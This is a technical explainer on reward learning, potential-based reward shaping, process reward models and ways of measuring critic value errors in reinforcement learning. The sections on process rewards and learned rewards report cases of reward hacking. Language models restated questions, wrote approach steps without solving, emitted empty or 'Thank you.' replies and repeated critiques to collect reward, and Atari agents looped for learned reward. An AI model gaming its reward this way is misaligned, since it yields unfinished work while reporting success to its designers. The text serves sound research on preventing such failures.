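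probability of choosing clip 1 = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 2 into about 0.88.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple case in which the assumption fails. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure in one corner, and every other square has a reward of 0. If neither of two clips shows the robot reaching the treasure, the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. People would probably choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, and the program can fit that choice only by assigning a reward to squares near the treasure.

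The second theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an extreme case. Each clip is a single step, both clips start in the same state, and people judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. The shared starting state cancels out, so each choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states directly or indirectly, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation with β = 1. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

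The third theorem applies this result to the three-state example, assuming that people's values match V*. The agent then ends up in the instrumental state for any ε below 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 1.01, so the failure occurs for almost any goal worth reaching.

The closest real evidence that Marklund and colleagues cite comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent stayed at the top rung. The top rung is easy to reach and the agent can collect learned reward there indefinitely, whereas completing the level ends the game and stops all further reward. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and rarely caught him. This case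 is less clear, because the agent also seemed to receive learned reward for jumping at the suspect and missing, which Marklund and colleagues count as a separate problem. Both games fit their account, but nobody measured how much of the learned reward in either game consisted of value.

A reward learned from people's choices can be harmless. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) assumed that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. The usual reward-learning program then learns the advantage of each action under the best policy. An agent can safely use the exact advantage as a reward because the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less. An agent therefore can't earn more by repeating a loop than by taking the best actions.

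When someone compares two single steps from the same state, both accounts of human judgement predict the same choice, because the value of the starting state cancels out. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues let the learned reward depend only on a state, so it cannot reflect whether the agent gained or lost value by moving there. Knox and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well, and they also compared clips with different starting states.

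Errors in the learned advantage can bring the problem back. If each step of a four-step loop wrongly earns 0.01, the agent gains 0.04 per lap and, without discounting, never has a reason to finish. If every loop loses a little, the agent has a reason to end the episode as soon as it can. Training on choices between clips of equal length does not rule out either error, because adding the same constant to every step leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that performance improved greatly when the training clips included steps after the end of an episode, all with a reward of 0. These steps gave the program a fixed point of comparison, but some bias towards or against ending the episode often remained.

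### Paying for changes in value

Advantages are safer than values as rewards because they measure a change. Designers encountered the underlying problem long before they began learning rewards from people. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving closer to a goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ(s), which can be any number attached to each state, such as a guess at how promising the state is. On a step from s to s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

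F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up these extra rewards over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(S₀₊₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(S₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

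*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same result from the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the best policy's action values Q*(s, a) gives the equation for the shaped task, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than this kind of shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

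The potential can be the value function itself. In the three-state example, with no discounting, the agent would receive an extra 18.6 on entering the instrumental state, 1.2 on reaching the goal and −19.8 on returning to the common state. These add up to 0 over a cycle. Staying in the instrumental state adds nothing, because the potential does not change. The reward per step therefore remains about 0.19 for cycling and −1 for staying. An agent rewarded with the value itself would receive 18.6 for every step it stayed.

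The shaped reward, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), has the same form as a TD error, with the potential Φ in place of the critic's estimate. This is why an actor can learn from a critic without coming to prefer states merely for their high values. Knox and colleagues point out that if the potential is V*, the average shaped reward for an action is its advantage. The agent can then act well by looking only one step ahead.

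Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, even when the potential Φ is wrong. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values are higher by Φ(s). The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience can correct. But a value estimate used directly as a reward is a permanent part of what the agent is trained to maximise, so more experience only makes the agent better at collecting it.

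### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires a potential of 0 at the end of every episode. Suppose a maze has two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 1. The right exit gives a reward of 0, but the designer has assigned it a potential of 3 because it is next to a treasure room. If the left exit's potential is 0 and there is no discounting, leaving by the right exit earns 3 and leaving by the left exit earns 1, each minus the potential of the starting square, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit. Setting both final potentials to 0 removes the extra 3. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a final potential of 0 as the only requirement on the potential itself when episodes have a finite length.

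The shaping term must also use the task's own discount factor. In a discounted task, the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the safe term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 1% of the next state's potential on every step, even when it stays where it is, which repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* states that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, citing work by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a prediction of how much text a language model has left to write as the potential, recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if it changes. Both positions make sense, because the result depends on which number the program subtracts. The terms still cancel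 if the program adds a number when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same number when the agent leaves. If the potential is updated in between and the program subtracts the new number, part of the reward remains.

Even a correct shaping term does not guarantee faster learning. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states. But shaping can also help. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted exploration bonuses into potential-based form. In two grid-world tasks, this kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training.

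### Step-by-step reward models for language models

Designers can train a language model with a process reward model, which gives more detailed feedback than a terminal reward alone because it scores every step of a solution. Some process reward models are effectively value estimates. *AgentPRM* (2025), for example, trains one to predict the probability of eventual success after each action, although it also argues for measuring progress. If such scores are added up as rewards, the model receives reward repeatedly for being in a promising position.

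In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) scored each step by the chance that another model, the prover, would go on to solve the problem. When they used a strong prover's success rate directly as the reward, the trained model rephrased the question instead of solving it. If a prover succeeds 90% of the time from any sensible starting point, ten restatements of the question earn 9 points, while a correct three-step solution earns at most 3.

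"Rewarding Progress" recommends rewarding each step for the change it makes in the success rate of a prover, a model that tries to complete the solution from that point, in addition to rewarding the final answer. A step that only restates earlier work then earns about 0. With this reward, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters gained more than 7% in test accuracy over training on outcome rewards alone, and needed five to six times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step, so its success rate hardly changes and carries little information. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes.

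This method uses the idea of a potential but lacks the full guarantee. Each step gets credit for its own progress and for the final outcome, but not for the progress of later steps. If later progress were included, the progress terms would telescope, and on average the update would favour the same steps as training on the outcome alone. Leaving it out lets the method credit good steps in answers that later go wrong, but also removes the exact cancellation that the proof relies on.

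Other process reward models learn to judge whether each step is correct, rather than to predict success. Their scores can still diverge from the outcome in a similar way, because the language model can collect them without finishing the problem. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained such a reward model on human judgements of individual steps and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. With the usual sum of step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The reward model gave high scores to steps that set out how to approach a problem, and the language model learned to produce these steps without solving the problem.

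Replacing the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps made training much more stable, since extra good steps no longer add to the total. Using the best saved version of each model, the benchmark average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on verified answers. But with step rewards alone, the run still failed around training step 270, when the model began to write irrelevant or empty responses such as "Thank you.", which the reward model scored highly.

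Cheng and colleagues found that verified answers for 10% of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), however, reports that training with a supervised process reward model led to reward hacking, meaning high reward for behaviour the designers did not want, in every model tested, even with verified answers for 10% of the data. The paper's unsupervised reward model caused a milder form in Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to write one correct step of a solution and stop. A small share of verified answers can therefore help, but it does not reliably prevent the problem.

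Averaging the scores creates a different loophole. If a correct step scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an answer with one mistake in five steps averages 0.8, and adding 15 easy correct steps raises the average to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that weighted a verdict on the whole answer at 60% and the average step score at 40%. During training, reward and the number of steps rose together. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same critique many times. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

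Giving the bonus for each milestone only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such a bonus can still change which course of action is best. A detour to an irrelevant milestone increases the agent's total reward if the bonus exceeds the reward lost by taking the detour. A potential-based reward would cancel the bonus by the end of the episode.

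Several recent methods for language models use differences in potential, with varying claims to the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) compares whether a model can answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. Its proposition requires the final potential to be 0. In practice, the method applies the reward to whole responses and normalises it across a group of answers to the same question, so the paper presents the theorem as support for the form of the reward and claims no guarantee for the full system. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount factor that depends on length to discourage long-winded reasoning. If the task itself has no discounting, a shaping term with a discount of γₖ leaves a penalty of (1 − γₖ)Φ(s′) on each step, so it deliberately changes what the model is rewarded for.

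*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sets the question's potential to 0 and adds up the changes in potential over the whole response. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the finished response. This cancellation alone doesn't guarantee that the best policy is unchanged, because a response can still earn more reward by ending with reasoning that the scoring model rates highly.

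## How to measure the gap between a value estimate and the outcome

A program can read out a critic's estimate at any moment, but researchers can't observe the true value directly because it is an average over everything that might happen next. To find a value error, they have to compare the estimate with something else, such as returns from new runs starting in the same state, the critic's own estimate one step later, or its estimate for an altered version of the scene.

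### Monte Carlo values

The most direct check is to put the agent back in the same state many times and see how much reward it collects. The tester saves a state, lets the agent act from there to the end of the episode K times under its present policy, and averages the returns:

V_MC(s) = (G⁽¹⁾ + G⁽²⁾ + … + G⁽ᴷ⁾) / K

The critic's estimate minus the average return of the K continuations equals the value error plus random noise. If the agent receives a terminal reward of 1 or 0, the average is the share of continuations that succeed, and its standard error is √[p(1 − p)/K], where p is the true chance of success. With K = 32 and p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.09, so a true value of 0.5 could easily be measured as 0.4 or 0.6. Halving the standard error requires four times as many continuations, and reducing it to 0.01 would require 2,500.

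States with a nearly certain outcome need fewer continuations. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. They ran 128 continuations from each state, then added 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 to either side of the estimate or the total reached 256. A state with a 5% success rate meets the 0.04 limit after the first 128, while the interval for a state with a 50% success rate still extends about 0.06 to either side after 256.

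The method works only if the tester can restart the agent from the middle of an episode. This is easy with a language model, whose state is just the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses such restarts during training to replace the critic, and points out that Gym, a standard library of test environments, only allows restarts from the beginning of an episode. A physical robot is harder still, because someone would have to put every object back where it was. Without restarts, the tester has one return per visit to a state, which is enough to estimate the average error over many states but gives little information about the error at any one of them.

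If a simulator's saved state includes the random number generator, every continuation restarted from it may draw the same random numbers, and K identical returns contain no more information than one. Time limits can also distort the average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes episodes that end naturally from those that a time limit cuts off before all the reward has arrived. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step forever and γ = 0.99. The true value is 100, but continuations that stop after 100 steps return only 63.4, so a correct estimate would look 36.6 too high.

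The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of critic at five stages of training. At each stage they took 512 responses per critic, chose nine points in each response, spaced a tenth of a response apart, and ran 128 continuations from each point. They ran about 5.9 million continuations in all. They acknowledge that the method can miss changes between points. Kazemnejad and colleagues reduced the computation by estimating one value for each reasoning step instead of one for each of the tokens, or word fragments, that a language model writes one at a time.

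A Monte Carlo value measures only the return, and only in the buildings where the tester runs the continuations. If the can-collecting robot earns reward by repeatedly dropping the same can into its bin, the continuations will confirm its high estimate. The tester can detect this by also measuring the intended outcome in each continuation, such as how many cans are left in the building.

### Scores that summarise many states

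The simplest summary is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimates and the reference values. If the reference is a single return, the score includes the randomness of the return itself:

E[(V(s) − G)²] = (V(s) − v(s))² + variance of G

For a state with a 50% success rate, the variance of the outcome is 0.25, so even a perfect critic has a mean squared error of 0.25 against single outcomes. Its mean squared error against averages of 32 continuations would be about 0.008.

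Explained variance relates the errors to how much the returns vary:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

A score of 1 means that the estimates follow the returns exactly, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than giving every state the same estimate. Adding 10 to every estimate doesn't change the score, so the score can't reveal a constant error. The related measure R² penalises a constant error, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that on a fixed test set it is only a rescaled mean squared error. Reporting R² alongside mean squared error therefore adds no evidence.

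A tester can check calibration without restarts by grouping states with similar estimates and comparing those estimates with the group's average return. If the critic is well calibrated, about 70% of the states with an estimate of 0.7 should end in success. This check reveals critics that are generally too optimistic, but it can miss opposite errors within a group because they cancel out. In the earlier example, TD(0) valued the red and green lights at 0.5 each, although their true values were 1 and 0. Their average return is 0.5, so the critic is perfectly calibrated even though both estimates are off by 0.5.

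For choosing actions, the order of the estimates matters more than their size. One can test the order by generating several possible next steps from one state, running continuations from each to measure its value, and checking whether the critic ranks the steps the same way. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that critics for language models barely beat chance at this. The ranking from continuations can also be wrong. If two steps have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, 32 continuations from each will put them in the wrong order about one time in five, and a perfect critic would then appear to be wrong.

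Wang and colleagues measured how often the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value between neighbouring points. Guessing would be right about half the time. To reduce the effect of noise, they also calculated the score using only changes larger than one estimated standard error, which left between 32% and 48% of the intervals. Some noise remains, because a change of this size appears about a third of the time even when the true value has not moved. They had tested the two critics on responses from different models, and the filter kept different intervals for each, so they also compared both critics on the same responses.

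These scores can disagree sharply. The following invented example has one successful and one failed episode:

| Episode | Quantity | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | True value | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Success | Critic | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Failure | True value | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Failure | Critic | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

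The critic gives every state in the successful episode a higher estimate than any state in the failed one, and its average estimate for each episode equals the average true value. Its estimates explain 53% of the variance in the true values, but at all six steps they move in the opposite direction from the true value.

Li and colleagues separate these two abilities by splitting the mean squared error into the error in each episode's average and the error in the differences around that average. In the table, the first is 0 and the second is 0.049. They also measure how much of the variation in values occurs within episodes, which here is 0.4% for the estimates and 40% for the true values. They found a similar pattern in critics for language models and named it value flattening.

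Such a critic can give the actor misleading feedback. When the only reward comes at the end, with no discounting and λ = 1, the advantage estimate for each step is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the step. In the successful episode, the step from state 1 to state 2 lowers the chance of success by 0.1 but gets an advantage of 0.24. The next step raises the chance by 0.4 but gets an advantage of only 0.23.

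### Bellman error

The Bellman error is much cheaper to compute because it only requires recorded steps and the critic's own estimates. In symbols, it is

ε(s) = V(s) − E[R + γV(s′)]

To see how this relates to the value error, write each estimate as the true value plus an error, V(s) = v(s) + Δ(s), and substitute:

ε(s) = v(s) − E[R + γv(s′)] + Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

True values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the first two terms cancel:

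ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

The Bellman error is the value error minus the discounted expected value error at the next state. If every estimate in a continuing task is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 everywhere. In a task with episodes, the Bellman error at the last step would be the full 10, because no estimate follows it.

The chain of three cues shows the same effect. After three episodes without reward, the estimates were 0.531 for A, 0.391 for B and 0.109 for C, while all the true values were 0. The Bellman errors were 0.141, 0.281 and 0.109. The Bellman error at A was only about a quarter of A's value error, which equals the sum of all three Bellman errors. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues proved a general version for discounted tasks in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022). The value error at a state equals the average Bellman error over the states that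 follow, weighted by discounted visits and divided by 1 − γ.

Calculating the value error from Bellman errors requires the sign of every Bellman error, but researchers usually report only the average size, which is far less informative. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that with γ = 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It is near the bottom of that range when errors alternate between positive and negative, and at the top when all the estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

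Missing data make the problem worse. The earlier states X and Y both have a true value of 0, but suppose each now has its own estimate. If the data contain only the step from X to Y, estimates of 99 for X and 100 for Y give a Bellman error of 0 on the data when γ = 0.99. So do estimates of 99,000 and 100,000. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the data omit a state and action that the policy could reach from the data.

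*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example in which the owner of an engine decides whether to keep or replace it at low or high mileage. The data cover every combination except replacement at high mileage. If the value estimate for that combination is 10 too high, the other three estimates can have Bellman errors of 0 and still be between 7.36 and 9.00 too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. They estimated the values of a fixed expert policy in several ways. One method minimised the squared Bellman error directly, as in Baird's residual gradient method. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, used a target network. The training data came either from the expert or from noisy versions of it. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with value errors as a percentage of the average true value:

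| Method | Training data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | Expert | 1.11 | 6% |
| Direct minimisation | Noisiest | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Expert | 45.58 | 2% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisiest | 483.69 | 10% |

With direct minimisation, the noisiest data reduced the Bellman error to about a sixteenth but made the value error ten times as large. Fitted Q-evaluation had much higher Bellman errors but more accurate values. The survey found a milder mismatch in a model of economic growth, with data covering only 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Direct minimisation reached a Bellman error about 1,500 times lower than a fitted method did, but the value errors were nearly the same, at 7.38 and 7.31.

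The Bellman error is a poor way to choose between training methods, but it can still help to track one method on on-policy data. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method and tested them on the expert's own behaviour, lower Bellman errors were associated with lower value errors.

Randomness also complicates the measurement. In the earlier example, where a state leads equally often to states worth 1 and 0, a perfect critic has a Bellman error of 0, but each observed TD error is +0.5 or −0.5, so the mean squared TD error is 0.25. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulations without randomness.

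### Changing the cue

Monte Carlo values and Bellman errors can show that an estimate is wrong, but not which feature of the scene is responsible. A tester can check a suspected cue by moving or deleting it, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the estimates. Researchers have done this in a video game by moving a coin away from its usual place.

Suppose the robot's training buildings always had five cans in the kitchen and none in the meeting rooms. The tester builds all four combinations of room and cans in a simulator and gets these invented results at the doorway:

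| Situation | Critic's estimate | Monte Carlo value |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, five cans | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kitchen, no cans | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Meeting room, five cans | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Meeting room, no cans | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The estimates are almost exact in the two situations from training. But changing the meeting room to a kitchen raises the estimate by 4.3, although the true effect is 0, and adding five cans raises it by 0.6, although the true effect is 5.

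The Monte Carlo column is needed because a change in the estimate may be correct. For example, removing a door might correctly lower the estimate if the robot can no longer enter. The Monte Carlo value also depends on the robot's current policy. If the robot ignored cans in meeting rooms, the Monte Carlo value there would be 0 even with five cans on the table, and the low estimate would be accurate. To see the missed opportunity, the tester would have to compare that value with what a better policy could collect.

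A grey rectangle over the kitchen sign removes the sign but also creates an image unlike anything in training, which alone may change the estimate. Replacing the sign with something plausible, such as the wall that would be behind it, is safer. The tester can also cover an irrelevant object of the same size and see how much the estimate changes. Reading the critic's estimates takes very little compute, so most of the effort goes into building the scenes and running continuations. A more serious limitation is that someone has to suspect the cue before testing it.

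The same approach can expose a bad reward if the tester changes the intended outcome while keeping the reward fixed. For example, the robot can collect five different cans in one scene, but can only drop the same can into the bin five times in another. If the critic estimates 5 for both scenes and both returns are 5, the critic is accurate and the reward is at fault.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows how strongly each part of an image or text affects an estimate, often as a coloured overlay. It can suggest cues the tester had not thought of.

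The simplest map uses the gradient, meaning how much the estimate would change after a tiny change in each input. This takes one backward pass through the network. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change, so it takes one extra estimate per patch. Integrated gradients start from a neutral input, such as a black image, and average the gradient along a straight path to the real one:

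attribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂V/∂xᵢ along the path

The attributions add up to V(x) − V(x′), the difference between the value estimates for the real input x and the neutral input x′.

A map can still leave open what would happen if the cue disappeared. Consider three critics that receive a light and a tone, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. All three give a value of 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent:

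| Critic's formula | Gradient for the tone | Integrated gradient for the tone | Estimate without the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light + tone, with a maximum of 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half of light + half of tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Light × tone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients give the same result for all three critics, although the critics react very differently when the tone is missing. The gradient distinguishes them here, but it is 0 for the tone in the top row, where either cue is enough to produce the full value. Occluding the cues one at a time would also give 0 for both in that row.

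Attributions also depend on the choice of neutral input. If that input is a black image, a black object gets an attribution of 0 because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0, even if the critic relies on the object. A bright patch over the kitchen in the map does not show whether the critic responds to the cans, the tiles or the shape of the room. An attribution map contains no returns, so it cannot measure value error. It is most useful for suggesting which cues to change in a controlled test.

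### The reward that a value function implies

Another approach is to ask what reward would make the critic's estimates correct. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

implied reward(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

A critic's implied rewards are the rewards that would make its value estimates correct. For example, a critic might give an empty kitchen a value of 5 and the rooms that follow a value of 0. Those estimates would be correct if the robot received 5 points for reaching an empty kitchen. By the definition of the Bellman error, the implied reward equals the actual expected reward plus the Bellman error. In the chain of three cues after the reward stopped, the implied rewards for A, B and C are 0.141, 0.281 and 0.109, although the agent receives nothing. On familiar data with a known reward, computing implied rewards therefore adds no information beyond the Bellman error, but it can make the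 error easier to interpret.

Calculating the reward implied by a value estimate requires an assumption about what happens next. Suppose the estimates are 4.5 for a corridor, 5 for the kitchen and 1 for an office, with γ = 0.9. If the robot always goes from the corridor to the kitchen, the implied reward for the corridor is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If it always goes to the office, the implied reward is 3.6, and if it goes to each half the time, the implied reward is 1.8. The same value function therefore implies different rewards under different policies. Different dynamics also change the implied reward, for example if a door sometimes sticks and leaves the robot in the corridor.

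A small percentage error in a value estimate can also produce a large percentage error in the implied reward. If an agent earns 1 per step forever with γ = 0.99, every true value is 100. A 1% error in one state's estimate changes the implied reward at that state by 1, which is as large as the actual reward.

An agent whose value function implies an unusual reward may still behave normally. With potential-based shaping, two agents can behave identically even though their value functions imply different rewards.

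### Which method finds which fault

A low error score from the training buildings does not rule out a faulty reward or errors that appear only in new places. Finding a faulty reward requires comparing the results with what the designer wanted, and finding the other errors requires changing the test situation.

| Method | Wrong estimates in training | Wrong estimates in new situations | Reward that misses the intended outcome |
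|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo values | Yes, if restarts are possible | Only with continuations in new situations | Only if the tester also records the intended outcome |
| Summary scores | Yes, but each overlooks some errors | Only with reference values from new situations | Only with scores for the intended outcome |
| Bellman error | Partly, because errors can cancel | Partly, with data from new situations | No |
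| Changing the cue | Partly, if the altered scene also occurs in training | Yes, for the cues tested | Yes, if the edit changes the intended outcome but not the reward |
| Attribution maps | No, but they can suggest causes | No, but they can suggest cues to test | No |
| Implied reward | Partly, like the Bellman error | Partly, if the assumed dynamics and policy fit the new situation | Only if the designer compares it with the intended outcome |

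## Experiments on value errors in games and control

The agents in these experiments are tested on the same games or mazes they were trained on, so any gap between their estimates and their returns comes from learning itself. Most are versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image. Like other forms of deep Q-learning, DQN has all three parts of the deadly triad. According to Plaat, most research had for some time used linear estimates because they had better guarantees. After DQN's first successes, experimenters began to study when deep networks converge despite the triad.

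### Estimates and returns on Atari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested whether maximisation bias makes DQN's estimates too high. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged its highest action value at each step. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted returns it obtained from the states it visited. Accurate estimates would have matched this average by the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts.

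These games gave DQN favourable conditions, since they were deterministic and the network had about 1.5 million weights. In a smaller demonstration without noise, van Hasselt and colleagues made the true values of ten actions equal in each state, then fitted a curve for each action to the exact values at a few states. The curves were inaccurate between those states, and the highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every known value but produced larger overestimates elsewhere.

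Double DQN changes only how DQN computes its learning target. The current network chooses the best next action, and the target network, a lagged copy of the current one, supplies that action's value. With all other settings still tuned for DQN, the value estimates came much closer to the actual returns. The median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. When games started from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and further tuning raised it to 116.7%.

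In the first of these tests, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18. It scored 617% in *Road Runner*, compared with 233% for DQN, but only 21% in *Centipede*, compared with 63% for DQN.

The harm was clearest in *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, where DQN's scores dropped just as its value estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN was much more stable in both games, although it also has all three elements of the deadly triad. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore attributed the instability to overestimation rather than to the triad alone. Their measurements are averages over many states, so they do not show how wrong the estimate was in any particular state.

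### How often values diverge

The mathematical examples of divergence do not show how often it happens in practice. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. Any estimate beyond that had to be wrong, and they called this soft divergence.

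No run diverged without limit. Estimates often exceeded a million, but typically fell back below 100. The researchers reproduced this pattern by adding a second adjustable weight, u, to the earlier example with states X and Y, whose estimates were w and 2w. The estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). They grow at first, but u grows too, which brings the ratio between the two estimates closer to 1 and weakens the feedback. Both estimates then settle at the correct value of 0.

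Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which uses no target network. The rate was 33% for a version that reduced maximisation bias but still took its values from the current network. With Double DQN's target, it was about 10% for every network size. The target network and the correction for maximisation bias therefore both reduced soft divergence.

The researchers also varied each part of the triad. To reduce bootstrapping, they added up three or ten real rewards before using an estimate. To make learning more off-policy, they used prioritised replay, which trains more often on stored steps with large TD errors.

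| Change | Method | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step targets | Q-learning | 94% to 21% |
| From small to larger networks | Q-learning | 53% to 67% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Q-learning | 52% to 77% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Double Q-learning | 2% to 23% |

They had expected larger networks to diverge less because such networks would behave more like a table, which cannot diverge in this way. The results contradicted this prediction, but larger networks still played better. The best configuration combined a large network, uniform replay and ten-step targets with the plain Q-learning rule, so a rule that is unstable with one-step targets can work well with longer ones.

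The rates do not measure typical value error, because a limit of 100 detects only impossible estimates. A run can pass the test with an estimate of 50 for a state worth 5, but it fails if a single estimate is extreme. The rates also describe the early part of learning, since each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth as long as training in the 2015 experiments.

### How an error crosses a wall

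Bootstrapping can cause lasting errors even when learning is on-policy and converges, as in the example of the red and green lights. Suppose a thin wall separates the robot's kitchen, where it finds cans, from an empty storeroom. If the critic receives only map coordinates, nearby points on opposite sides of the wall have almost identical inputs, and a smooth network will give the storeroom side too high a value. TD learning then uses that value in the targets for the rest of the storeroom.

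Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, called this "leakage propagation". They simulated an agent that moved at random through two-dimensional mazes with walls and small reward zones. A network learned values from a fixed set of 100 recorded runs, with γ = 0.99. For comparison, they simulated 1,000 runs from each point on a grid and averaged the returns.

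Monte Carlo learning's errors stayed close to the walls, but TD learning's errors spread far into the surrounding areas. In a maze with two sealed rooms and a reward in only one of them, TD learning overestimated values in the empty room, where every true value was 0. It also seemed to underestimate values in the room with the reward, as if the zeros had spread there from the empty room.

Penedones and colleagues worked out the spread exactly for a simple chain. Every reward is 0, but the network's limitations fix the estimate at the wall at some positive number, E. From any other position, the agent steps away from the wall with probability p and towards it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is below 0.5. At s steps from the wall, TD learning settles on

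V(s) = E·rˢ, where r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

Suppose E = 10 and p = 0.4. Ten steps from the wall, the estimate is about 6.4 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.45 with γ = 0.9. Monte Carlo learning would give 0 in both cases, because it fits each position to the returns that follow it. Leakage therefore gets worse as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

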